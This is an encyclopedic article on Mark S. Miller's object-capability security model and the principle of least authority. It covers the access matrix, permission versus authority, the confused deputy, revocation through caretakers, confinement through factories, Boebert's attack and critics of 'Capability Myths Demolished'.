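# Mark S. Miller on object-capability security and the principle of least authority

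## Object capabilities and the principle of least authority

Object-capability security is an approach to computer security in which a program can affect only the things it holds a reference to, and needs no further permission to affect them. A reference here is an ordinary programming pointer from one part of a running system to another, except that no program can forge one. The approach goes together with the principle of least authority (POLA), the rule that a program should have only the authority its task needs. The more familiar alternative is the access-control list (ACL), which is kept with each file or other resource and records which users may do what to it. With ACLs, a program usually gets all the rights of the user who started it.

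Mark S. Miller, an American computer scientist, has worked on object capabilities for much of his career. He graduated from Yale in 1980, worked on the early hypertext project Xanadu, and became the main designer of E, a programming language built on object capabilities. His doctoral thesis at Johns Hopkins University, *Robust Composition* (2006), is his longest account of the object-capability model. Agoric, a company that works on smart contracts, lists him on its page *Mark S. Miller* as its chief scientist, a former research scientist at Google, and a senior fellow of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit.

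Miller credits the capability model to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who in 1966 described a supervisor program for running many computations on one machine. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Jonathan Shapiro, who also supervised his thesis, call their work "a new look at the original capability model" and limit themselves to operations that the 1966 design already offered. They complain that later researchers had "proved" capability systems unable to enforce policies that working capability systems were already enforcing.

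### The access matrix

The standard picture of access rights comes from Butler Lampson. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, drew a table with a row for each subject, the smallest unit of computation that can have access rights of its own, and a column for each resource that a subject might want to use. Each cell holds the kinds of access that the subject has to the resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain the table with three subjects and three resources. A case of the same size, with three users and three invented files, looks like this:

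| | payroll.txt | minutes.txt | notices.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, write | read | – |
| Bob | – | read, write | read |
| Carol | read | – | read, write |

The middle column is the ACL for `minutes.txt`. It lets Alice read the file and Bob read and change it, and it does not list Carol. Alice's row is a capability list, which lets her read and write `payroll.txt` and read `minutes.txt`. Lampson described both forms because most cells in a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole table would waste memory.

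The access matrix shows which rights each subject holds at one moment, but not how a right passes from one subject to another. It can therefore make ACLs and capabilities look like the same information stored in two ways, which is the first of three "myths" Miller disputes. Lampson did supply rules for passing rights, and he noticed that they had an odd consequence. A subject with a copyable right could copy it into any other subject's row, so a supervising program could not stop a subordinate program from cooperating with an independent third one. (Lampson's example was cheating on a test.) As a possible fix, he suggested that the giver should also need a right over the receiver. The object-capability model has a requirement of this kind built in, which accounts for much of its strength.

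### How an object gets a reference

The object-capability model treats everything, including subjects and resources, as an object. An object combines code with private state and acts only when it receives a message. Its state consists of references to other objects. A reference designates an object, confers the right to use it, and carries messages to it. A capability is a reference to anything other than plain data. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold, and a message can include other references as arguments.

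The object-capability model governs references, but not plain data that a program can guess or calculate. Any object that can compute a number can have it, and Miller and Shapiro note that this applies to a private cryptographic key as much as to the number 3.

Miller gives objects human names, so Alice, Bob and Carol here are pieces of running code. He lists four ways that Bob, starting with no special privileges, could come to hold a reference to Carol, and gives a line of E code for each except the first.

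1. Initial conditions. Bob already has the reference at the moment the analysis starts. Every analysis has to start somewhere.
2. Creation, which Miller calls parenthood. Bob runs `def carol {...}`. At that instant Bob is the only object with a reference to Carol.
3. Endowment. Carol exists, Bob does not, and Alice holds a reference to Carol. Alice runs `def bob {...carol...}`, and the new object Bob has the reference from the beginning.
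4. Introduction. All three exist. Alice runs `bob.foo(carol)`, which sends Bob a message named `foo` with a reference to Carol as its argument.

Rights spread among existing objects by introduction. To introduce Bob to Carol, Alice needs a reference to Bob to send the message and a reference to Carol to include in it. The word `carol` in Alice's code is a local name for a reference, so sending Bob the name alone would not give Bob access to Carol. Replies also require a reference. In the model, when Alice asks Bob a question, the message carries a reference to a new object that Alice created to receive the answer, so Bob can reply without a standing reference to Alice.

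Miller's slogan is "only connectivity begets connectivity". To prove it, take two groups of objects with no references between them, and no outside object with references into both. An assignment inside an object can drop or move a reference, but cannot produce a new one. A newly created object has only the references its creator supplied, and at first only its creator refers to it, so it joins its creator's group. An introduction between the groups would require an object with references into both, and there isn't one. Since no single step can connect the groups, no series of steps can.

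Garbage collection, the automatic recycling of memory, depends on the same reasoning. The system can safely discard an object that nothing can reach, because nothing will ever reach it again. For security, the more useful case is two groups of objects connected only by a single object. What passes between the groups then depends on that object's code, so a reviewer knows which code to check. The result covers only messages sent by the rules. Miller and Shapiro set aside covert channels, in which one program signals to another through a side effect such as how busy it keeps the processor.

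All of this fails if there is a fifth way to get a reference. Miller and Shapiro name three things that a language has to forbid:

- Forged pointers. C++ lets code turn an integer into a pointer, so an object can compute an address and use whatever lies there.
- Direct access to another object's private state. With it, Bob could lift the reference to Carol straight out of Alice's variables.
- Mutable static state, meaning shared global variables that code can change. One object leaves a reference in the variable, and another object with no path to the first picks it up.

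C++ fell outside the object-capability model because of its pointers. Java, as it stood in 2003, fell outside because of its static variables, and so did Smalltalk. All three are object-oriented languages, but ordinary object-oriented programming neither needs these loopholes nor rules them out. A programmer who wants security as well as working code has to know what objects cannot do, in addition to what they can. Java was not far from fitting the model. Miller's thesis describes Joe-E, a restricted form of Java in which, among other limits, static variables must be constants that hold only data that can never change.

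### Permission and authority

Suppose again that Alice and Bob are two users, and that the system lets Alice but not Bob read `/etc/passwd`. Alice can read the file aloud to Bob or send him copies without breaking any rule of the system. Bob lacks permission, which is the right to use a thing directly, but he still has the authority to read the file, because authority covers every effect a subject can cause, directly or through others. Miller also applies this distinction to writing. If Alice puts whatever Bob asks into the file, then Bob has authority to write it.

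Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder, who in 1979 separated *de jure* from *de facto* transfers of information. Miller does not use it consistently. *Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" more loosely, to mean any ability of a subject to access a resource.

The difference matters most when somebody tries to prove a system safe. Say a security officer will accept an arrangement only if Bob can never affect Carol. Looking up Bob's current permissions is easy, but misses everything he could do through Alice. The exact answer lies in what Miller calls eventual authority, EA, the set of all pairs in which the first party will come to be able to affect the second. Calculating EA is intractable, since it depends on what all the programs involved will do. What the officer can do is calculate a larger set that is sure to contain it. One such set,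 TA, uses only the topology of the references and assumes that every program does the worst its references allow. Another, BA, also takes into account the known behaviour of some programs that the officer has reason to rely on. The three sets nest:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If the pair Bob→Carol is missing from BA or from TA, it is missing from EA too, and the arrangement is safe. TA is easier to calculate, but using it means rejecting many harmless arrangements. Miller argues that earlier security researchers reasoned only from the topology, as if every program were hostile, and so overlooked programs written to restrict what passes through them. His usual example is the caretaker, a forwarding object with an off switch. His criticism seems logically fair, but anyone using BA has to be right about the code they are relying on.

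### Least authority

Solitaire is Miller's usual example of POLA. The game needs to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a score to one file. According to Miller and Shapiro, on all the widely deployed operating systems of 2003 it ran with all of its user's authority. It could search the user's email and sell the contents to the highest bidder without breaking any of the system's rules. Because this requires no bug in the operating system, they locate the flaw in such systems' basic approach to access.

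POLA is closely related to an older rule from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), who wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and to leave fewer programs to audit when something went wrong. Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether a "privilege" is a permission or an authority, and that the two readings differ enormously. For example, a program whose only permission is to send requests to a helper has very little permission, but it has a great deal of authority if the helper will overwrite any file on request.

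The 1975 paper gives some support to the narrower reading, since Saltzer and Schroeder say they emphasize direct access to information throughout. But they also call this emphasis perhaps the chief defect of their approach, because they see no conceptual reason to separate direct access from indirect. Miller's version is therefore better read as settling a question they left open than as correcting a mistake.

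How much authority does a task need, though? Miller's answer is that it depends on how the program learns which things to work on, and he shows this with two Unix commands that have the same result. The first is:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, hands `cp` two strings of characters. `cp` then has to find the files that the user meant by those strings and open them itself. For that it needs the use of the user's whole directory of names, and because the user might have typed any name at all, it needs to be able to read and write any file that the user can. The second command is:

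`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

Here the shell looks up the names and opens `foo.txt` for reading and `bar.txt` for writing. It passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are handles to the open files, so `cat` never has to look up a name. The two descriptors are all the authority `cat` needs for this job.

On an ordinary Unix system, both programs run with all of the user's authority. `cat` could still copy the file if it had only the two descriptors, but `cp` could not. The *least* authority that `cp`, as designed, can work with is therefore the user's entire file system. A tighter policy cannot fix this, because the excess comes from passing `cp` file names instead of descriptors.

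Miller and Shapiro find it ironic that Unix supports both the `cp` and `cat` styles but its documentation explains only the first as access control. In their view, an object-capability system differs from Unix mostly by dropping the `cp` style, and less by elaborating the `cat` style. File descriptors fall slightly short of true capabilities because, as *Capability Myths Demolished* points out, an ACL controls the socket through which one process passes a descriptor to another.

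With the second command, the shell still has broad authority, since it must be able to open any file the user might name. The user benefits because only one program needs that authority, instead of every program.

### Why security cannot be a separate layer

`cp` needs too much authority because nobody can predict which files a user will name, and anyone who sets a program's rights in advance faces the same problem. This is the main argument of *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005). A conventional sandbox reads a policy file when the program starts and grants a fixed set of rights, but the least authority that the program needs changes as it runs. A word processor needs one letter now and a different one later, and whoever writes the policy can't know which letters those will be. So the policy either grants too much and leaves the user exposed, or grants too little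 and breaks the program. Some sandboxes ask the user to grant more rights as the program runs, which in practice means a stream of dialog boxes.

The missing knowledge becomes available when somebody makes a request. A user who double-clicks on a spreadsheet indicates which file the program should edit. An object that sends `bob.foo(carol)` specifies what Bob should work on. Both acts designate something, and both happen for reasons unrelated to security. If the designation also carries the right to use the thing designated, as a reference does, the program gets the authority it needs when it needs it. Miller and colleagues describe this as authority "just-in-time, not excess authority just-in-case".

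That is why they deny that security is a separable concern. They borrow from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner has the local knowledge needed to coordinate everyone's plans. Likewise, no administrator of a large system understands every component's duties well enough to say what the least authority for each would be, but the programmer who writes a request knows what it is for. They write that one cannot make a program modular by adding a modularity module, and they think the same is true of access control. They accept that a designer may set security aside for a while to think clearly about something else, but they object to allocating access rights separately from designing the program.

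Miller and colleagues want the principle of least authority (POLA) applied among the people in an organisation, among the applications one person runs, among the modules of an application, and among the objects inside a module. The gains should multiply across these levels. If POLA at each of three nested levels left a quarter of the exposure, a sixty-fourth would remain overall. They argue this from the nested structure, without measurements, and say they do not yet know how to quantify the effect.

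Their hardest case is the email program, which they consider the worst of the applications ordinary people use because it legitimately needs a dangerous combination of rights. The user would have to grant some of these rights in advance, such as the connection to the mail server, rather than with each request. The program's authority can still be divided internally. In the design they sketch, a small startup module receives all of that authority and passes each part of the program only what it needs. The third-party encryption library, for example, does not get the authority to read the address book and mail itself to the user's friends.

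## The case against access-control lists

Access-control lists (ACLs) suit the way administrators think. The list kept with `minutes.txt` in the earlier example names Alice and Bob, whom an administrator may know, and shows in one place who can use the file and how. If Bob leaves the company, the administrator deletes his entry and Bob can no longer open the file. With capabilities, the same information is spread among all the programs that hold references to the file. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying that ACLs appeal because administrators can list subjects "whose identities they can know and reason about, such as humans".

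The paper attacks three beliefs that it describes as common wisdom by 2003. The Confinement Myth is that capability systems cannot stop rights from spreading to untrusted programs, and the Irrevocability Myth is that they cannot take access back. The Equivalence Myth is that ACL systems and capability systems are formally equivalent. This sounds less critical of capabilities, but anyone who believes it has little reason to switch to them.

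### One matrix, two systems

The Equivalence Myth comes from the access matrix, whose columns are ACLs and whose rows are capability lists. Specialists believed it too. David Wagner, a security researcher at Berkeley, agreed to go on record in the paper as having thought that the two were roughly equally expressive until one of the authors convinced him otherwise.

Miller's first answer is that two systems can have the same access matrix but different rules for changing it. Suppose Bob wants Carol to see `minutes.txt`. In a typical ACL system, only the file's owner or an administrator can add Carol to the list, so if Alice owns the file, Bob has to ask her. In an object-capability system, Bob can send Carol his own reference to the file, whoever created it, but only if he also holds a reference to Carol. The two systems can therefore start with the same nine cells and have different matrices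 after one step.

According to Miller and colleagues, most people remember and teach Lampson's table without his rules for changing it. Including the rules doesn't make ACL systems and capability systems equivalent, because the two use different rules.

The second answer is that the references run in opposite directions in the two systems. In an ACL system they run from the resource to its subjects, so the list stored with `minutes.txt` contains the name "Bob". Bob's program holds no reference to the file and needs another way to identify it, usually a shared set of file names. In a capability system, Bob's program holds a reference to the file, so it needs no shared file name, and nothing stored with the file has to mention Bob.

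An ACL also needs a name for every subject on it, and someone has to update the list as subjects come and go. That is manageable for employees but not for running programs, which start and stop all the time. ACL systems therefore tend to treat everything a user runs as a single subject, identified by the user's account. Phone operating systems often treat each app as a separate subject. *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an essay on the blog Habitat Chronicles, describes this as a variation on the same model. Even then, two running copies of one app share their rights. In a capability system, each running copy can hold its own references, and nobody has to update a central list when a new one starts.

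ACLs and capability systems also differ in who can change access rights. Someone who can change one entry in an ACL can generally change the entire list, while a subject in a capability system can manage only the references it holds.

### Four models and seven properties

Miller and colleagues blame much of the confusion on the word "capability", which people use for several different designs. They distinguish four models:

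- ACLs as columns is the ordinary arrangement, with a list kept at each resource.
- Capabilities as rows is the same matrix stored by subject, with nothing specified about how rights move.
- Capabilities as keys is a popular analogy. Each resource sits behind a locked door, and people carry unforgeable keys that they can copy for anyone they like. SPKI, a scheme in which signed certificates grant access, comes close to this.
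- Object capabilities is Miller's own model, in which capabilities are object references.

They then define seven properties, A to G, and check each model for them:

| Property | What it requires | ACLs as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No Designation Without Authority | Picking out a resource always brings the right to use it | no (impossible) | unspecified (possible) | no | yes |
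| B. Dynamic Subject Creation | Subjects can create new subjects as they run | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| C. Subject-Aggregated Authority Management | The power to edit rights is grouped by subject, not by resource | no (in practice) | yes (in practice) | yes | yes |
| D. No Ambient Authority | A subject must select which right it is using | no | no | yes | yes |
| E. Composability of Authorities | Resources can also be subjects | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
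| F. Access-Controlled Delegation Channels | X needs access to Y before X can pass Y a right | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| G. Dynamic Resource Creation | New resources can come into existence as the system runs | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Property D rules out ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. A Unix program that calls `open()` supplies a file name but no credentials, and the call succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. Miller and colleagues compare this to doors without keys that open by magic when the right person walks up.

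Property A implies Property D, but D does not imply A. Every request must identify a resource. If identifying a resource always brings the right to use it, then every request includes that right, and the requester selects it by making the request. In the keys model, a person must select a key, which satisfies D, but can point to a door without having its key, which violates A.

Least privilege, the older rule that the principle of least authority (POLA) refines, requires Properties B and G, though they do not guarantee it. A user who wants to start a program with only some of the user's own rights needs the system to treat that running program as a separate subject, which is Property B. Property G is needed because people create and delete files constantly, and a system with a fixed set of resources can't express a limit on a file that did not exist when the system was designed. Properties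 E and F matter for revoking access and for confinement.

All four models have Property G, so it does not distinguish them. Miller and colleagues include it because of "POSIX capabilities", a Unix mechanism that divides an administrator's powers into a fixed set of flags. One flag, `CAP_CHOWN`, lets its holder change the owner of any file on the system, and no flag limits this power to one particular file. Despite its name, the mechanism lacks the fine control of a capability system. Ordinary Unix and Windows NT file permissions lack all of the other properties, A to F.

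Miller and colleagues call only the object-capability model a "true" capability model, because every major capability system they know of uses object references.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran its Fortran compiler by typing:

`RUN (SYSX)FORT`

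Here `SYSX` is a directory and `FORT` is the compiler. A customer could also supply the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler kept statistics in `(SYSX)STAT` about which language features people used. To let it write there, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory. The billing records, `(SYSX)BILL`, were in the same directory.

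One customer learned the name `(SYSX)BILL` and supplied it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler's licence allowed it, so the operating system opened the file and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody added the licence. After that, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for which file. A deputy is a program that manages authority from several parties, and it is confused when somebody manipulates it into misusing that authority.

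Hardy explains why the obvious repairs don't work. If the compiler refused to write to other directories, it would block customers who had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting everything in `SYSX` would block people with legitimate access to files there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code. Checking only for `BILL` would leave other sensitive files exposed, including `STAT`.

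The engineers added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing explicitly between its licence and its customer's authority. This would have blocked the customer's request. But some programs soon needed to choose among more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things to protect. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen ANDs and ORs.

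With capabilities, the compiler starts with a reference to the statistics file, and the customer passes it a reference to the output file. The customer may still type a file name if a shell looks it up with the customer's own rights, as in the earlier `cat` example, so the compiler does not need to handle file names. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no writable reference to pass, so an attempt to use that file for output fails before the compiler starts work.

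The problem persisted after timesharing. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile web page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site, such as a bank, and the browser automatically attaches the visitor's login cookie. The bank receives a valid cookie and can't tell that the request originated from the hostile page. In *ACLs don't*, Tyler Close blames the ACL model itself for this attack. Close argues that the model cannot make correct decisions in interactions among more than two parties, because messages do not retain the information those decisions need.

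### What capabilities do not prevent

A deputy can still mix up references it properly holds. Suppose the compiler has one reference to the billing file, for recording charges, and another to the customer's output file. If a programmer swaps the two variables, the debugging output overwrites the billing records just as before. Miller and colleagues concede that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. A deputy still has to remember what each reference is for, and one that tries every reference it holds until one works risks the same confusion. Object capabilities provide context, because a reference arrives as part of a request and the programmer can tell what the sender wants done with it.

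Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) tested both the equivalence claim and the confused-deputy claim mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a small programming language in which each memory cell has an owner, and ran it under two sets of rules. The access-control rules let a program hold a reference to any cell, but they check its rights when it writes. The capability rules stop a program from obtaining any write reference that it is not allowed to use.

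They proved that the access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, but not the reverse. For example, if a program stores a forbidden reference in a cell but never writes through it, access control lets the program finish, while the capability rules stop it. This confirms Miller's informal argument that the two systems are not equivalent. However, the proof uses capability rules that check every value against an explicit policy, much as Firefox does for references passed between domains, and many object-capability systems have no such policy.

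The results on confused deputies are less favourable to capabilities. Rajani and colleagues call a program safe if, for each cell the attacker wants to change, the attacker either cannot influence the final value or could have written that value directly. A simplified version of Hardy's compiler passes this test under the capability rules and fails it under access control. They then describe two attacks that the capability rules do not stop. In the first, a privileged program copies whatever it finds in an unprotected cell into a protected one, so the attacker decides what the protected cell will contain without supplying a reference. In the second, a privileged program writes 41 or 42 to a protected cell depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker has set.

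Rajani and colleagues can stop all such attacks with capabilities alone only by banning privileged code from holding references to the cells under attack, except where the programmer has marked the code as deliberately acting for someone else. They say this makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking which parties have influenced each value would stop the attacks without that ban, but it slows programs down.

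Whether this counts against Miller depends on how one defines a confused deputy. Hardy's compiler used the wrong authority, whereas the copying program uses the intended reference for its intended purpose but writes bad data. Many programmers would call that a failure to check input. Miller and colleagues claimed only that an attacker could not reach a forbidden resource by designating it, and the formal work supports them. The copying attack does count against broader claims. Rajani and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. *What Are Capabilities?* counts many kinds of injection attack as confused deputies, so a reader could easily conclude that capabilities would stop them all.

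### Principle, practice and the paper's critics

In the ACL column of the table, only Property A is marked "impossible". Properties B and C are marked "no (in practice)", which means that Miller and colleagues knew of no ACL system that had them. Lampson had in fact suggested that subjects could be individual processes. The paper's conclusion that least privilege is infeasible with ACLs depends on the lack of B, so it is a judgement about existing systems and the burden of maintaining their lists, and a better ACL system could overturn it.

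The "no" for Property D also seems too strong, since Hardy's engineers did give a conventional system a way to choose between authorities, even if it worked badly. The argument from designation is harder to rebut. However detailed the lists become, a program in an ACL system still identifies a file through one mechanism and gets permission to use it through another.

USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, rejected *Capability Myths Demolished* in 2003. In *Notice of New Thread*, Miller (2003) linked to the rejection and invited readers to discuss "our failure to convince", but did not give the reviewers' reasons. The site that hosted the rejection later went offline, which Miller (2017) lamented in *Old e-lang and cap-talk archives*.

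Miller did not treat the paper's rejection as a refutation. In a 2009 argument on a web-standards mailing list, Adam Barth doubted that a committee could settle a disagreement dating back to the 1970s. Miller (2009) replied that ACL advocates should concede if they had no defences left after 40 years. He challenged Barth to cite any scientific response to the refutations Miller had listed, and told readers to study the rejection, "especially Boebert's criticisms". One of the main arguments the paper disputed was W. E. Boebert's 1984 claim that capability machines could not enforce a standard secrecy rule.

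In February 2015, Jerry Leichter made a more specific objection on a cryptography mailing list. He thought the paper "a nice piece of work" but said that it "cheats a bit". He argued that it answers claims about what capabilities can't do by extending capabilities, but doesn't allow ACLs to be extended in the same way. As an example of extended ACLs, he cited the VMS operating system, which he vaguely remembered combining a file's own list with lists for the process, the group and the whole system. He also said that the paper's examples were picked to favour capabilities.

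Bill Frantz, whom the paper thanks for comments, replied that it uses no extensions to the object-capability model. Hydra, an early object-capability system, dates from 1971, and the Cambridge CAP computer and KeyKOS followed later that decade. Frantz has a good case on the history, but he does not address VMS. A list attached to each process could give an ACL system some of the finer-grained subjects that the table lists as missing in practice, but it would not provide Property A, because the program would still refer to files by name.

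In the same discussion, Peter Gutmann compared the paper to a hypothetical "Monorail Myths Demolished". He wrote that one can demolish all sorts of myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that needn't work in practice. He did not name a capability system that had failed, and the paper cites working ones.

*SoK: Capability Operating Systems*, a survey published at USENIX Security in August 2026, found that specialists still disagree about fundamentals, even the purpose of capabilities in the operating systems that use them.

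## Revoking access and confining programs

In the object-capability model, once Bob holds a reference to Carol, nobody else can delete it, not even the program that created Carol. Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell concluded in 2001 that with capabilities of this kind "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller calls this claim the Irrevocability Myth.

The Confinement Myth is older. W. E. Boebert argued in 1984 that an unmodified capability machine could not keep secrets from people with lower clearance. In 1989 Li Gong cited him for a broader claim, that such machines cannot confine programs at all, because "the right to exercise access carries with it the right to grant access". In *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (1997), Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues raised the same objection about web browsers, which run code from strangers. They argued that if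 two programs can exchange references, they can share their rights without the system's approval, so the user has to trust every program that receives a capability to protect it, and a browser may run any number of such programs.

### The caretaker

Miller takes his answer on revocation from David Redell's doctoral thesis of 1974. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have access to Carol for a limited time. Instead of sending him her own reference to Carol, she creates two small objects that share a variable:

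```
make_caretaker(target):
    current = target

    caretaker:
        on any message:
            if current is empty, report an error
            otherwise pass the message to current
                 and return the reply

    switch:
        on "revoke":
            current = empty

    return caretaker, switch
```

Alice calls `make_caretaker(carol)`, sends Bob the caretaker and keeps the switch. The caretaker forwards every kind of message, so Bob can use it as if it were Carol. To end his access, Alice sends `revoke` to the switch.

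Bob may have passed his reference to Ted in the meantime. He never had a reference to Carol herself, so he could give Ted only the caretaker:

| | Before Alice revokes | After Alice revokes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob holds | the caretaker | the caretaker |
| Ted holds | the caretaker | the caretaker |
| The caretaker's `current` holds | Carol | nothing |
| A message from Bob or Ted | reaches Carol | fails |

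Alice cuts off everyone who got access through Bob without needing to know who they are. Bob can also put a second caretaker in front of Alice's and give Ted that one, so that he can later cut Ted off and keep his own access.

A long chain of caretakers slows messages down. Miller and colleagues report that KeyKOS and EROS, two capability operating systems, avoid most of this delay by storing where each chain leads. A more serious weakness is that Carol might answer one of Bob's messages with a direct reference to herself, which would let him bypass the caretaker. Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote that Alice has to assume Carol won't do this. A more thorough version of the caretaker, called a membrane, also wraps each reference that passes through it, so one switch controls them all. Neither version can recover information Bob has already copied.

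People still called the problem unsolvable in 2001, though Redell had solved it in 1974. Miller and Shapiro's explanation is that Chander and colleagues analysed only permissions. Bob never had permission to use Carol directly, so Alice had no such permission to revoke. He had permission to use the caretaker, and he still has it. He lost authority, his ability to affect Carol through another program, and a list of his permissions doesn't show that change. Chander and colleagues also let subjects pass capabilities to anyone, as in the keys model, where a resource cannot be a subject and so cannot act as a caretaker. Their claim is true of that model. Nobody can take a reference away from Bob, but Alice can use the caretaker to end the access it gives him.

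### The factory

In 1973, Lampson described the confinement problem, in which a customer wants to use a service program without letting it leak the customer's data. In Miller and Shapiro's example, the customer is Cassie and the service is a calculator program by Max, whom she doesn't trust. They compare her situation to buying a pocket calculator in the days before wireless, when the buyer could safely enter financial data because no wires came out of the box.

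In the object-capability model, references take the place of wires. If Max gave Cassie a calculator that was already running, she couldn't tell whether it held a reference back to him. She therefore accepts only his code, and supplies the references herself:

1. Cassie and Max both have access to a factory maker, a small program whose behaviour Cassie trusts.
2. Max gives the factory maker his code. It returns a factory, an object that contains the code and no references to anything but data. Max sends the factory to Cassie.
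3. Cassie checks that the factory carries a stamp that only this factory maker can apply.
4. Cassie asks the factory for a new calculator, and lists the references it should start with.

The new calculator has Max's code and only the references Cassie gave it. Since a program can gain a reference only from something it is already connected to, the calculator cannot reach Max unless Cassie has given it a path to him. She can be sure of this without reading his code. If she makes two calculators, they can't communicate unless she connects them.

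Miller and Shapiro conclude that object capabilities are not "discretionary" in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, which is that whoever creates a file may authorise anyone else to use it. Many people had assumed that capabilities were discretionary and therefore could not confine programs. In a discretionary system, the calculator could create a file, put Cassie's data in it and authorise Max to read it. In the object-capability model, the calculator would also need a reference to Max.

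*Improving Security and Performance for Capability Systems* (Karger, 1988) criticised an earlier attempt at confinement in Hydra, where a confined program lost the right to store anything in objects that existed before it started. An editor that saved recovery copies to an existing file would stop working, even if it leaked nothing. Karger called the inability to confine programs a major problem for capability systems, but he acknowledged that KeyKOS achieved confinement with factories. He criticised its speed, because a program handling secret data could read less secret data only through a trusted filter, which took two calls between protected programs. His own design let the program read the memory directly.

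Miller and colleagues answer Wallach's objection by pointing out that two programs can share references only if they can communicate, which a system can prevent. They say that Wallach and colleagues appear to overlook this possibility. That is a little unfair, because Wallach and colleagues do consider blocking every channel between programs, but judge it problematic for Java, where shared static variables were one such channel at the time. The objection was therefore good against adding capabilities to Java as it stood, but it does not apply to a system where references are the only channel.

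### Boebert's attack

Boebert's argument concerns systems that rank people and files by level of secrecy. The *-property (pronounced "star property") is the rule that information must not flow from a higher security level to a lower one. To enforce it, a system lets each subject write only at its own level or above. A companion rule lets each subject read only at its own level or below.

Suppose that Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance, and that there are two areas of memory called Low and High. A trusted program hands out references according to the two rules. Alice can read and write Low, and can write to High. Bob can read and write High, and can read Low. They can still break the *-property:

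1. Alice takes her reference for writing to Low and stores the reference itself in Low.
2. Bob reads Low, as the rules allow, and obtains the reference.
3. Bob reads a secret in High and uses his new reference to write it into Low, where Alice can read it.

Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works on the system Boebert described, but reply that it works only if Alice and Bob can send references wherever they can send data. Most capability systems, including KeyKOS, EROS and E, have separate operations for reading data and reading references. The trusted program can therefore let Bob read data in Low without letting him read references there, so the attack fails at step 2. Shapiro and Samuel Weber proved in 2000 that any capability system with separate controls on data and references can enforce both confinement and the *-property.

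The attack does succeed where a capability is only a string of bits, as in the Amoeba operating system, because the system can't distinguish the capability from other data. This kind of system can be repaired. In one that Karger describes at Monash University, capabilities contain passwords, and the operating system combines each password that allows writing with a secret value that differs between processes. Bob could read Alice's password in Low, but it wouldn't work for him.

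Miller and Shapiro give another answer, which works even though messages in their model can carry references. Cassie uses Max's factory to make two calculators, Q with secret clearance and Bond with the higher top-secret clearance. She wants Q to be able to send numbers to Bond, and nothing to pass the other way. She connects them with a "data diode", named after the electronic part that lets current flow in only one direction:

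```
stored = 0

writer:
    on write(n):
        if n is an integer, stored = n
        otherwise report an error

reader:
    on read():
        return stored
```

Q gets a reference to the writer and Bond gets a reference to the reader. If Q tries to send Bond a reference, as Alice did through Low, the writer rejects it because it isn't an integer. Q can't read the number it has written, and Bond can't send anything back because the reader has no operation that changes `stored`.

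By the time of Miller's papers, KeyKOS also had KeySafe, a detailed design for enforcing the *-property. Boebert wrote in 2003 that his 1984 paper was "no more than an offhand remark", and that it mattered because it prompted a 1987 paper by Richard Kain and Carl Landwehr. According to Miller and Shapiro, the 1987 paper made essentially the same claims about object-capability systems as Boebert's, and supported them only by citing and summarising his paper.

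### Programs that enforce policy

The caretaker, the factory and the diode are ordinary programs, and *Paradigm Regained* counts such programs as part of a system's protection. An analysis that treats every program as hostile therefore understates what the system can enforce. It has to assume that the caretaker might give Bob a reference to Carol and that the diode might pass references from Q to Bond, even though both programs were written not to do so.

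An analysis of this kind can fail to show that an arrangement is safe either because the policy is unenforceable or because the analysis leaves out the code that enforces it. Miller and Shapiro think the claims of impossibility are wrong because they rest on analyses that left out this code.

One could object that this proves too little, since any general-purpose computer can run a program that enforces any enforceable policy. Miller and Shapiro agree that asking whether a policy can be enforced at all is useless for comparing systems, and propose asking how much one has to build. Cassie needed only a few lines of code, did not inspect or alter Max's program, and relied on the underlying system for everything else. This test is reasonable, but they don't apply it to ACLs, so it only partly answers Jerry Leichter's complaint that Miller allows extensions to capabilities but not to ACLs.

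Programs that restrict access must also be correct. Wallach and colleagues sketched one, an object meant to limit its holder to one directory by adding that directory's name to the front of every file name. They warn in a code comment that a safe version would have to handle `..`, which refers to the parent directory. Without that check, the holder could use `..` to open files outside the directory.

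### What the patterns leave out

Bond could still send Q a secret through a covert channel, without using a reference. Bond keeps the processor busy for a second to signal a 1 and stays idle for a second to signal a 0, and Q reads the digits by timing its own work. In a side channel, a program leaks information unintentionally, for example when its running time depends on a secret key.

Miller and Shapiro exclude both kinds, saying their paper is about models, not implementations. They acknowledge that they solve only the part of Lampson's problem that involves permitted messages. The exclusion matters most for the *-property, which is meant to stop leaks even when someone with high clearance is trying to cause them.

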